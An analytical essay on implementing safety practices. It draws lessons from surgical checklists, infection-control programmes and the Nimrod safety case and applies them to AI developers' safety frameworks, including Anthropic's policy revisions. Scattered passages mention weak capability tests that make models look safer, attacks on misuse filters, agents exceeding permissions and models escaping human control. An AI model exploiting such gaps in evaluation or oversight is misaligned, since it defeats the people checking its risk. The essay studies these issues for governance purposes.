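Poor execution is the obvious explanation for Ontario's results, and some evidence supports it. In *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, Mayer, Sevdalis and Rout studied five British hospitals, where teams completed the whole checklist in 62% of cases. The odds of a complication were more than 40% lower in those cases, but partial completion brought no such benefit.

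But this kind of comparison exaggerates the benefit of the checklist, as a Dutch study cited by Urbach and colleagues shows. Patients whose teams completed the full list had less than a quarter of the odds of death seen before the hospital introduced it. Patients whose teams skipped it had odds 57% higher than before. Skipping the checklist can't plausibly be more dangerous than not having one. More likely, teams skipped it when a patient was bleeding and there was no time to talk, and those patients were already more likely to die. The same bias makes full completion look better than it is. Execution probably matters, but these studies can't show how much.

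The original study may also have exaggerated the benefit. Its hospitals volunteered, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from other improvements. Selective publication adds to the exaggeration once thousands of hospitals have adopted a practice. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adoption and three had significantly more. If only those six had published their results, readers would have concluded that the checklist worked.

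Surgery tends to get safer over time, which should have made the checklist look more effective than it was. That trend could therefore explain the Ontario result only indirectly, if hospitals had adopted the useful steps before they adopted the list. Their patients also had less to gain on average, because around 61% of the operations were day surgery and about a fifth were on eyes.

The study was large enough to detect a fall in deaths as big as the pilot's, but not one of 5% or 10%. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. A checklist could prevent many complications in a hospital that often forgets to give antibiotics and has someone pushing for change, but very few in one that already gives them and introduces the checklist to meet a reporting deadline. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

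### Later trials

When the Ontario study appeared, no one had tested the surgical checklist in a randomised trial. Haugen and colleagues published one from Norway in 2015. They introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, using those still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. The trial makes it hard to dismiss the pilot result as a mere trend, although the staff again knew what was being tested and only two hospitals took part.

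Results from larger programmes are mixed. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme to introduce the checklist, and a 2017 study found that their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in three years. The state's other hospitals did not improve, but hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme may well be improving in other ways too. Roybal, Tsao and colleagues note in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* that Keystone Surgery, a checklist-based programme in Michigan, reduced neither complications nor deaths within 30 days.

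Lagoo and colleagues found no change in children's outcomes in studies where hospitals introduced the checklist without a plan for getting people to use it. In a broad programme for children's heart surgery in 17 developing countries, the odds of death fell by 29% in the first year. But the checklist was only one part of that programme, so the improvement may have come from its other parts.

Reviews haven't settled the matter, because most of the studies they combine are observational, and combining studies can't remove any bias they share. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, published in 2024, covers 13 studies from 2009 to 2021, none of which is a randomised trial.

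A trial of a different WHO checklist is in some ways more troubling. Semrau and colleagues (2017) tested a safe childbirth checklist in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, with coaches who visited birth attendants to help them use it, and had results for more than 157,000 mothers and their babies. After two months of coaching, attendants carried out 72.8% of the recommended practices, compared with 41.7% where there was no programme. Yet the mother or baby died, or the mother had a severe complication, in 15.1% of cases with the programme and 15.3% without it.

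With so many births, low statistical power is unlikely to explain the result, and observers saw attendants following more of the checklist. This is therefore a results gap, because better conduct was not enough to improve outcomes. Possibly this was because attendants still missed more than a quarter of the practices, or because clinics may need skills or equipment that a checklist can't provide.

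### The infection programme in Michigan

A central line is a tube that doctors put into a large vein to give drugs and fluids to very sick patients. Bacteria can travel along it into the blood and cause an infection. Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan had cut their average rate of these infections from 7.7 to 1.4 for every 1,000 days that patients had a line in place.

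The units had a checklist of five measures: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, preferring the vein beneath the collarbone, and removing lines the patient no longer needs. The Michigan study had no control group, but a later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the background trend.

In 2011, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, working with people who had run the programme, argued that the checklist, which got much of the public credit, was only part of the explanation. They proposed that units improved partly because they wanted to keep up with one another, met regularly, and came to see the infections as a problem they could solve themselves. Regular infection counts put pressure on units that lagged behind. The programme's leaders used several methods at once, mostly persuasion with an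 occasional threat.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it afterward. Nobody had observed the Michigan units at the time to see whether they worked this way.

### The English copy

England tried to reproduce the result between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan, which more than 200 intensive care units joined. The first group of adult units started with 3.7 infections per 1,000 line-days, and the programme ended with an overall rate of 1.48, comparable to Michigan's. But the units joined in four groups at different times, and those still waiting improved just as quickly as those already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, where the programme wasn't operating, also fell at the same rate.

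The staggered start made it clear that nobody could say how much of the improvement the programme had caused. Otherwise, the programme would have looked like a great success.

For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) looked for the reasons by spending about 910 hours in 19 units and interviewing 98 staff. Seventeen of the units had joined the programme. Staff in one of these said it had transformed their work, staff in five said it had strengthened efforts already under way, and staff in the other 11 gave it little credit for anything they did.

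England had copied the technical content closely. The differences lay mostly in how the programme reached the staff.

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended steps | New to the units as a single checklist | Government policy since 2007 |
| Meetings | Workshops every six months for all units, with regular calls between them | Two training events for each group; calls stopped after poor attendance |
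| Who counted infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit decided for itself |
| Who led it | A prestigious university and the state's hospital association | A government agency |

Someone who compared only the two checklists would have found almost no difference in wording. If the 2011 account is right, several core components of Michigan's program were never in the checklist, so England could copy every line without adopting them.

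Many hospital staff in England thought they had already solved the problem. In one unit, somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Others saw the programme as another government order and suspected that officials would use the infection figures to shame them. In some units, senior doctors dismissed high infection rates as bad data but accepted low rates, even unreliable ones, as a sign that nothing needed to change.

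Staff in only 8 of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist while inserting a line, and staff in only two did so consistently. Elsewhere, staff used it as a form for auditing the work afterwards. Yet staff in most units, including the two that had not joined, washed their hands, cleaned the skin properly and used full sterile drapes. They had learned these habits during years of earlier campaigns. An inspector who looked only for proper use of the checklist would have failed most of these units, although their patients were getting much of the protection it was meant to provide.

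In the transformed unit, staff discovered by collecting data that their infection rate was high. A senior doctor there arranged for experienced nurses to watch each insertion and interrupt anyone who broke the rules, including him and the other senior doctors. In contrast, a junior doctor elsewhere described putting in lines with gloves as the only protection because the consultant did the same and wouldn't allow anything else.

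Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited each unit for a limited time, so they could have missed later changes. One of them had been the programme's senior clinical lead. They acknowledge that the campaign had some influence on the waiting units, so the comparison may have underestimated what the programme achieved. The study is better evidence of how people responded than of how many infections the programme prevented.

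### The Nimrod safety case

Hospitals can count infections every month and notice when a checklist isn't working, but aircraft operators may go decades without the accident their documents are supposed to prevent. Many of these operators rely on a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

In September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air. This hazard had been in the aircraft for decades.

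A few years before the accident, BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to find this sort of hazard. According to Haddon-Cave, the company left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, and so treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

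The safety case had an author, a customer and an independent adviser, so an auditor checking procedure could easily have found everything in order. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, so that the people responsible for the aircraft could understand and use them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would start by looking for danger.

This is one investigator's judgement of one accident, made in hindsight, so it can't show how often safety cases become a formality or how many crashes good ones have prevented. But an AI developer faces a similar temptation when it writes an argument for releasing a model. By then it has usually built the model, often has a launch date, and may have years of earlier releases that caused no catastrophe.

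### Applying the lessons to AI

The hospitals' experience with records is the easiest to apply to AI developers. A developer that reports completing every step in its framework provides about as much evidence as a hospital that reports using the checklist in 98% of operations. Even without agreement on how dangerous a model is, an observer could attend the meeting where the company decides whether to release it, and note whether the responsible officer had seen the test results and whether anyone could realistically have stopped the launch.

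The hospital evidence is less useful for explaining why an AI safety framework failed. Doctors had good reason to believe that timely antibiotics and clean skin prevent infections, so when a checklist brought no improvement, they could look first at how people had used it. AI developers don't have the same assurance that their measures work. If a company follows an adopted framework and a serious incident still occurs, the staff may have applied it badly, or the threshold and the filter may have been wrong from the start. The Indian childbirth trial showed that carrying out even well-supported steps more often doesn't always improve the outcome.

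Catastrophes are also too rare for counting them to show whether a framework works. If adopting a framework halved a company's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, its chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 82% to about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the framework had worked. Even data from more than 200,000 operations in Ontario couldn't establish or rule out a modest benefit from checklists.

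Developers can count smaller failures, such as successful attacks on a filter or software agents that exceed their permissions. Michigan's practice of having people from outside the unit count infections would be worth copying, since a company that counts its own failures can redefine them. But an infection harms a patient, whereas a filter's response to a prompt only suggests what might happen with a determined attacker. A developer could therefore reduce the number of smaller failures without reducing the catastrophic risk.

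England's staggered start may be the most useful method to borrow. A regulator planning to require outside checks of frameworks could start with a randomly chosen group of companies and add the rest a year later. It could then compare how often each group tested its models late or released one without the promised safeguard. This would be better evidence than a count of published frameworks, although with only a few dozen companies it would detect only large differences, and the waiting companies might improve in anticipation, as the English units perhaps did.

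## What determines whether the practices are carried out

Even if a framework is complete and a law requires the company to follow it, the company's staff still have to run the tests. Seven factors seem to affect whether they will. Researchers have measured some of these factors outside AI, while others are supported by argument or by one company's account of itself.

| Factor | Evidence outside AI | Evidence in AI |
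|---|---|---|
| Fit with the adopter's work | Comparisons of hospitals | Argument |
| Knowing which parts are core | Studies of health and social programmes | Argument and one insider's account |
| Staff, skill and budget | Studies of the same kind | A survey of people who publish models, and one company's review of itself |
| A person with power to stop a release | Observation of a few hospital units | Argument and one insider's account |
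| Cost of complying | Accidents and pollution at chemical plants | One company's history |
| Clauses about competitors | None | Argument |
| Outside checks and consequences | Comparisons of firms and of inspectors | A few public disputes |

Most of the measurements are correlations, so they are stronger evidence that a factor and good practice occur together than that one causes the other.

### A rule that never takes effect

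Suppose a firm with 40 employees sells an AI assistant to biology laboratories. It fine-tunes an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on laboratory manuals rather than training a large model itself. Its framework copies a large developer's rule to repeat the dangerous-capability tests after every fourfold increase in training compute (the number of computing operations used to train a model).

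Training the open model took 10^25 operations, and each round of fine-tuning adds 10^22, or 0.1%. A fourfold rise would take another 3 × 10^25 operations, or 3,000 rounds. At one round a month, the first retest would be due in 250 years. The first round of fine-tuning on the manuals might teach the model to help with dangerous viruses, and the firm could still truthfully say it was following its framework.

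The rule suits a company that keeps training larger models, but Anthropic paired it with another. From October 2024, Anthropic called for a new assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The firm copied only the compute condition and left out the one that applied to its own work.

The firm also copied a rule to guard its model's weights against theft. Anyone can already download those weights, so guarding the firm's copy protects no one.

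To repair the two rules, the firm has to go back to their purpose. The first rule is meant to catch a new dangerous ability before users find it. For this firm, it could read: "We test every newly fine-tuned model before release, alongside the open model it came from. We test the model again whenever we connect it to new tools, and at least every six months."

The second rule is meant to keep a dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it. It could read: "If our model scores more than five points above the open model on any of these tests, we keep its weights and our training data secret, and offer it only through our filtered service." The five-point margin is only an example, and a real firm would need one larger than the test's ordinary variation. If the open model is already dangerous, neither rule can change that, but the firm can refuse to build on it.

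The best evidence that a practice's fit with the organization matters comes from hospitals. Hospitals that adopted quality management early tended to tailor it to their own problems and gained more from it than later adopters. A children's hospital got its teams to follow the surgical checklist after rewriting it for child patients. Neither case separates the effect of fit from other influences.

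If the firm names its open model and that model's training compute is public, an outsider can use simple arithmetic to work out whether the firm's normal business could ever trigger the rule. Otherwise, the outsider can ask when the rule last applied.

### Fidelity and adaptation

Rewriting a rule is also risky, because the adopter may remove the part that made it work. Implementation researchers, who study how organisations put proven programmes into practice, discuss this risk in terms of fidelity and adaptation. Fidelity is how closely people deliver a programme as its designers intended, and adaptation is any change they make to suit their own circumstances.

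*A Conceptual Framework for Implementation Fidelity* (Carroll et al., 2007) measures fidelity by what staff deliver, how many of the intended recipients they reach, and how often and for how long they deliver it. Carroll and colleagues expected fidelity to depend on how complicated the programme is, what training and feedback staff get, how well staff deliver it, and how recipients respond. In their view, adopters may change a programme as long as they keep its essential parts, which researchers can identify by comparing versions with and without them.

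The choice of measure matters because an adopter can do well on one and poorly on another. Suppose a framework requires a full set of tests on every model before release. An adopter tests nine of its ten models, but runs the full set on only six, and finishes it before release for only three. The adopter can report that it tested 90% of its models, although it tested only 30% as the framework requires.

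Durlak and DuPre's review *Implementation Matters* (2008) drew on more than 500 studies of programmes to promote health and prevent problems such as violence and drug use. Programmes that staff carried out more fully tended to have better results. Many were effective at around 60% fidelity to the original design, and few exceeded 80%, so an adopter doesn't need perfect fidelity. But staff who follow a programme closely may also be better at their jobs, which would explain some of the difference in results.

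Nobody has compared versions of an AI safety framework in this way, so an adopter has to reason from the framework's purpose or ask people who worked with the original. One of them is Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of these policies with METR and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says most of the old policy's force came from a shared understanding within the company that leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He thinks the threat of having to stop training mattered less.

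If Karnofsky is right, a core component of the policy was never in its text, as seems to have been true of the infection programme in Michigan. But he was defending the decision to remove that threat, so he had a reason to think it unimportant.

An adopter that understands its source framework should be able to explain what it changed. If it can't say why it dropped a retest, for example, it probably didn't know what the retest was for. *The FRAME* (Wiltsey Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) sets out a scheme for recording what people changed in a programme, who decided to change it, why, and whether the core elements were kept. An adopter could publish a similar record with its framework.

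### Staff, skill and budget

Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In reviewing its first year under the policy, the company found that its latest round was three days late. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay was trivial, but the missing techniques could have been more serious, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is.

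Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. That reason is believable, but the longer interval also made the rule easier to keep. If a company with many specialists struggled with a three-month schedule it had set itself, a small adopter will probably find it harder.

Safeguards need even more people than tests do. Karnofsky lists some of the work behind Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons, which involved many people who had other priorities. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them cheap to run. Others dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure that companies selling Claude on other platforms used the same filters.

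The 40-person firm can estimate how much staff time the tests will take. If one round takes two engineers three days and the firm runs 12 rounds a year, it needs 72 days of work, about a third of one employee's year. A firm of that size can spare the time if it plans for it. Otherwise, it will have to take the days from the launch schedule.

In November 2026, Anthropic began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That is more than twice the invented firm's entire staff. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures give some idea of the work behind a paragraph about security that an adopter can copy in a minute.

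Outside AI, Durlak and DuPre linked better implementation to funding, training and staff skill, among other conditions. Within AI, model publishers blamed a lack of time for their incomplete model cards. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, and outsiders could ask an adopter for the same figures. Outsiders can also compare the adopter's test dates with its release dates.

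### A person who can stop a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model, reviews major contracts, checks whether the policy has enough resources, and interprets its wording. Karnofsky, who advised the officer, says the officer met regularly with many departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the filters. This job is useful in a company where each department can assume that another is handling a problem, even if the officer never blocks anything.

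The power to block is harder to judge. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. GovAI would go further and require the board's approval for any model above a certain level of capability.

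In a firm of 40 people, the founder may run both sales and safety, in which case requiring a safety sign-off adds little. The firm could instead let an outside director delay any release by 30 days, and require the board to give written reasons for overruling the delay. This puts almost no burden on the firm until the director uses the power, and any use leaves a record.

There is little evidence on whether it helps to give someone the authority to delay a launch. In the English intensive care unit that the infection programme transformed, nurses could interrupt senior doctors, but the unit had also started collecting better data, so it is unclear how much the nurses' authority contributed. No study compares AI companies that have such a person with companies that don't. An outsider can at least ask who holds the post, whether that person's bonus depends on launches, and whether they have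 ever delayed one.

### The cost of crossing a threshold

When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company may have to give up money to comply with its framework. The chemical industry's safety programme seems to have reduced accidents, which damage a company's own plant, but not pollution, which mostly harms other people. The closest case in AI is Anthropic, which decided in February 2026 that it could no longer promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

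Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Karnofsky thinks this commitment worked well when the safeguards were difficult but possible. He believes Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical misuse would not have become as strong without something very much like the policy.

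People at Anthropic generally understood the next set of safeguards to include protecting the weights from state-backed programmes. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the threshold, that one judgement would severely damage its business, and Karnofsky thought the public would gain little because competitors would carry on. He said this created pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but he wanted to remove it.

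Anthropic had much room for judgement in a decision it made the same month. On 10 February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. In July, Anthropic revised the definition again so that the new threshold would not count as crossed if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools.

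These changes fit Karnofsky's account of the pressure, but they don't show that Anthropic misjudged the model. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the threshold didn't require one. The definitions may also have improved. Outsiders can check whether a company tends to raise or narrow its thresholds just as its models approach them, and whether it has ever declared that a model crossed one when doing so was expensive.

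Anthropic gave several reasons for version 3.0. It had expected thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so that they were easier to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

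Its main argument was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish Risk Reports, and set public goals for safety that it describes as ambitious but achievable. Stronger protection of model weights against states is now a recommendation for the industry. Karnofsky compares the public goals to a runner's personal record, which he says a runner does better chasing than a world record.

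Critics objected first that Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the old policy had an exception for cases where competitors didn't take equivalent measures. But Karnofsky concedes that the policy easily gave the impression of a firm promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

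Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong asked where he had said so in advance. Others had, including Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes as predicting in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not accept the cost.

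GovAI objects that if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high but releases the model anyway, its warning will be less convincing than a pause would have been. A pause requires a sacrifice, so it would have been a believable signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. GovAI nevertheless became more positive about the new version, particularly because it thinks the Risk Reports and public goals make Anthropic more transparent. It also preferred honesty about the constraints to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

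Gallagher largely agrees with Anthropic that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. She concludes that companies need independent standards that bind all of them. Anthropic agrees that outside governance would be best, but it loosened its own rule in the meantime.

In November 2026, nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. It postponed training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and could extend the delay in January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

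This is evidence that a company can slow down without a binding rule. It is weaker evidence that a flexible policy works as well as a strict one, because Anthropic chose the date and the length itself, and no test result compelled it to act. The company's shares rose about 7% on the news. They had begun trading only 11 days earlier and had already fallen by about a third from their peak, so one morning's gain is little evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause.

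GovAI says many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's earlier versions, and worries that they will now weaken them without adding anything in return. Before following Anthropic, an adopter should check whether Anthropic's reasons apply to it. If a developer is two years behind the leaders, other companies may already have built the safeguards its next threshold requires. If it paused, it would not give anyone else the lead, and the world would lose little safety research. Such a developer has good reason to keep the older promise, at least for thresholds whose safeguards exist.

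Copying version 3.0 also causes problems. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its own first ones, but a company that never had such filters commits to little by copying that promise. Karnofsky admits that the text doesn't require a Risk Report or a set of goals to be good. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and press the companies with worse ones to improve. That may work for OpenAI or Google, but few people will read a 40-person firm's risk report.

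### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, strict filters on another won't make the world much safer. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that six companies' frameworks in force in October 2025 took competitors' models into account, explicitly or by implication. Anthropic and OpenAI had the clearest clauses, though Anthropic has since replaced its own.

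Suppose two firms each block 99% of attack prompts, so that 10 in every 1,000 get through, and both have copied a clause that lets them relax their safeguards to match a weaker competitor. An update then damages the second firm's filter, which now lets 50 through. The first firm's customers complain about blocked questions, so it invokes the clause and relaxes its own filter to let 50 through as well. When the second firm's engineers offer to repair their filter, a manager turns them down because the competitor also lets 50 through. Both firms have now adopted a temporary fault as their standard without breaking their frameworks.

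OpenAI's clause has conditions that would prevent this if the firms measured correctly. To relax its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor's are weaker, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. Under this last condition, the first firm could relax its filter to let 40 prompts through, but not 50. The second firm could not then cite the first as a weaker competitor, so its own rule would still require the repair. An adopter that omits this condition to shorten the clause removes a core part of it.

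Even the full clause depends on good measurement. If the second firm tests its competitor with unusually difficult prompts and finds that 60 get through, it may wrongly conclude that it can leave its own filter at 50. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess their own models and safeguards, and know even less about other companies'.

They also doubt that a second weak model adds little risk. A criminal may not know about the first, or may get more help by using both. Some dangers grow with each additional model. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that a company that recognises a danger, protects against it and later weakens the protection may find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

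They don't describe any company using such a clause, so this remains an argument about what could happen. Anthropic's newer commitments work in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with extremely capable models can show that the risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their protection, delaying its own work if necessary. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable. These commitments can raise standards once one company improves. But if both invented firms start at 50 and each waits for evidence that the other has improved, they will stay at 50.

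Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition for employees can also improve safety. When new employees joined because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. This is his own recollection, and an interested company might copy the text without carrying out the practice. He also accepts that Anthropic's strategy works best when the company leads, which speeds up the whole field.

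An outsider can check a framework for this risk by looking for clauses with words such as "comparable" or "other developers". The important questions are whether such a clause sets minimum safeguards and whether the company must announce that it has used the clause.

### Outside checks and consequences

Most of the other factors are easier to fake without outside checks. Management standards with outside auditors have a better record than the chemical industry's early programme, which had none. New York's auditors found many more possible violations of the hiring law than the department responsible for it had. These are the best measurements for any of the seven factors, but none comes from a safety framework.

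Anthropic's current policy shows how far a company will go voluntarily. It bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but it requires a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own officer, chief executive, board or Trust decides whether readers would need the removed information.

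Public goals with dates are easier to check than general promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to become at least as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and on 19 October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had completed the goal on 6 October. The public knows what Anthropic promised and when it was due, but still depends on Anthropic's account of the result, because Anthropic made the comparison and graded it.

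Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They could see what a company's own records leave out, as observers in operating rooms did. A small adopter can't host a permanent team, but it could let an outsider attend its release meetings.

Stronger consequences don't always make a company more likely to carry out its safety practices. Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews give staff a strong incentive to meet a safety goal, though the chemical industry's experience suggests that reputation alone may be too weak. But if crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous pause, and the company itself decides whether it has crossed, a harsher penalty gives it more reason to decide that it hasn't. An adopter that wants to keep a strict rule should therefore give that decision to someone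 the pause wouldn't hurt. An outsider can check this in the framework by looking at who declares a threshold crossed and who pays that person.
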